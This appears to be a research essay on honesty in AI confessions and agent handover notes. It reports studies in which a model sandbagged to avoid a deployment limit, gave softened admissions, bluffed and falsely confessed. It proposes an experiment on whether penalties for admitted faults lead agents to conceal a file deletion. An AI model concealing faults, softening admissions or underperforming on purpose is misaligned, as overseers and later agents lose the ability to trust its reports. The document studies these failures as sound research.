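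This argument is weaker for subtle faults. Suppose the judge would notice an omitted fault 1 percent of the time, but would misunderstand a complicated admission 10 percent of the time and mark it as inaccurate. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model scores better on average by reporting something minor and omitting the subtle fault.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compare confessions from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit a specific failure instead of saying it was unsure. The results seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which scoring above a limit would have stopped the model's deployment. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but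 a human record that admits an error and omits the motive would count as softened.

Better confessions don't necessarily mean the model has become more honest. If it was already willing to confess when asked, training may mainly have taught it to check its answer more thoroughly. To tell the difference, researchers would need a test in which the model knowingly lies in its confession before training. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept at limited scale.

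Barak and colleagues liken confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in for a reward and keep what it gained by cheating. This arrangement is far more generous than the waiver for pilots, which excludes deliberate violations and still lets the FAA record that a pilot broke a rule. It also does nothing to discourage cheating, as the word-count test shows. But a pilot reports only if he believes the FAA's promise, while training can reinforce confessions whether or not the model believes a promise.

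Developers could still undermine the protection by using confessions to decide which version of a model to keep. Admissions would then count against a version again, and versions that confessed less would have an advantage.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes separating the honest reporter more strongly from the model that does the work. The reporter is a small set of added weights that developers switch off while the model works, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves. Either method would help developers more than the next agent, which needs warnings about faults in the handover note it receives. The note could have a protected section for faults, but only if the grader of the main task never saw that section.

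### One mistake under three grading rules

A direct experiment could start copies of one agent from the same mistake and vary only how a grader scores their notes. For example, researchers could give the agent a software project with a clean-up script that deletes a settings file along with the temporary files. The agent runs the script without reading it, and the output lists the deleted files. The researchers save the run at that point, and each copy continues from there and writes a note for the next agent. The researchers would need several hundred different traps like this, and would keep some out of training for testing only.

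They should first ask another copy of the agent which files the script deleted. If the copy can't answer, an omission from the note may be an oversight, so they should leave that case out.

The table uses made-up rewards for the three rules. Under the first, an auditor compares one note in ten with the transcript and scores it zero if it conceals a deletion, so concealing one earns 0.9 on average.

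| Grading rule | Average reward for admitting the deletion | Average reward for leaving it out | Predicted disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer penalizes faults that the note reveals | 0.6 | 0.9 | Falls |
| The reviewer ignores those faults | 1 | 1 | Changes little |
| The next agent's success sets the score | 0.7 | 0.5 | Rises |

The outcome is the share of test-case notes that disclose the deletion. Suppose this share starts at 70 percent and ends at 30, 68 and 85 percent under the three rules. The difference between 30 and 68 percent would then be the effect of penalizing admitted faults. If disclosure instead fell to 30 percent under both reviewers, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as training generally shortening notes.

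Changing the audit rate would test the explanation further. With these rewards, silence and admission earn the same average reward when the auditor checks 40 percent of notes. If the penalty drives concealment, disclosure should fall when the auditor checks 10 percent and rise when he checks 50 percent. With 400 test cases per rule, a difference of 10 percentage points would be nearly three times its standard error. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's comparisons, runs with identical settings ended between 20 and 47 percent honest.

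An equal number of cases should contain no deletion, because models sometimes confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a specific, sinister-sounding confession from a comparison model with no planted fault. If an agent reports a deletion in 80 percent of the cases that had one and 30 percent of those that didn't, its admissions are much weaker evidence for the next agent than the 80 percent figure suggests.

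The researchers should also count softened admissions separately. Barak and colleagues' judge sorted confessions by whether they tied the bad behavior to a specific failure, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty, left it out or denied it. Sorting the notes into the same categories would show whether "deleted the settings file" had turned into "some files may need restoring". Under the third rule, a separate test of the next agent's work would show whether the notes had helped that agent or had only raised its score.

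After training, the researchers could ask the agents that left out the deletion about it directly, with no penalty for the answer. They could also look for the information in the model's internal activity. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's setups, a simple statistical test of that activity, fitted before training, could still detect the truth after the model had learned to bluff. If an agent still has the information, changing how notes are graded might get the agent to include it again. If the agent doesn't have it, an automatic list of deleted files would help the next agent more.
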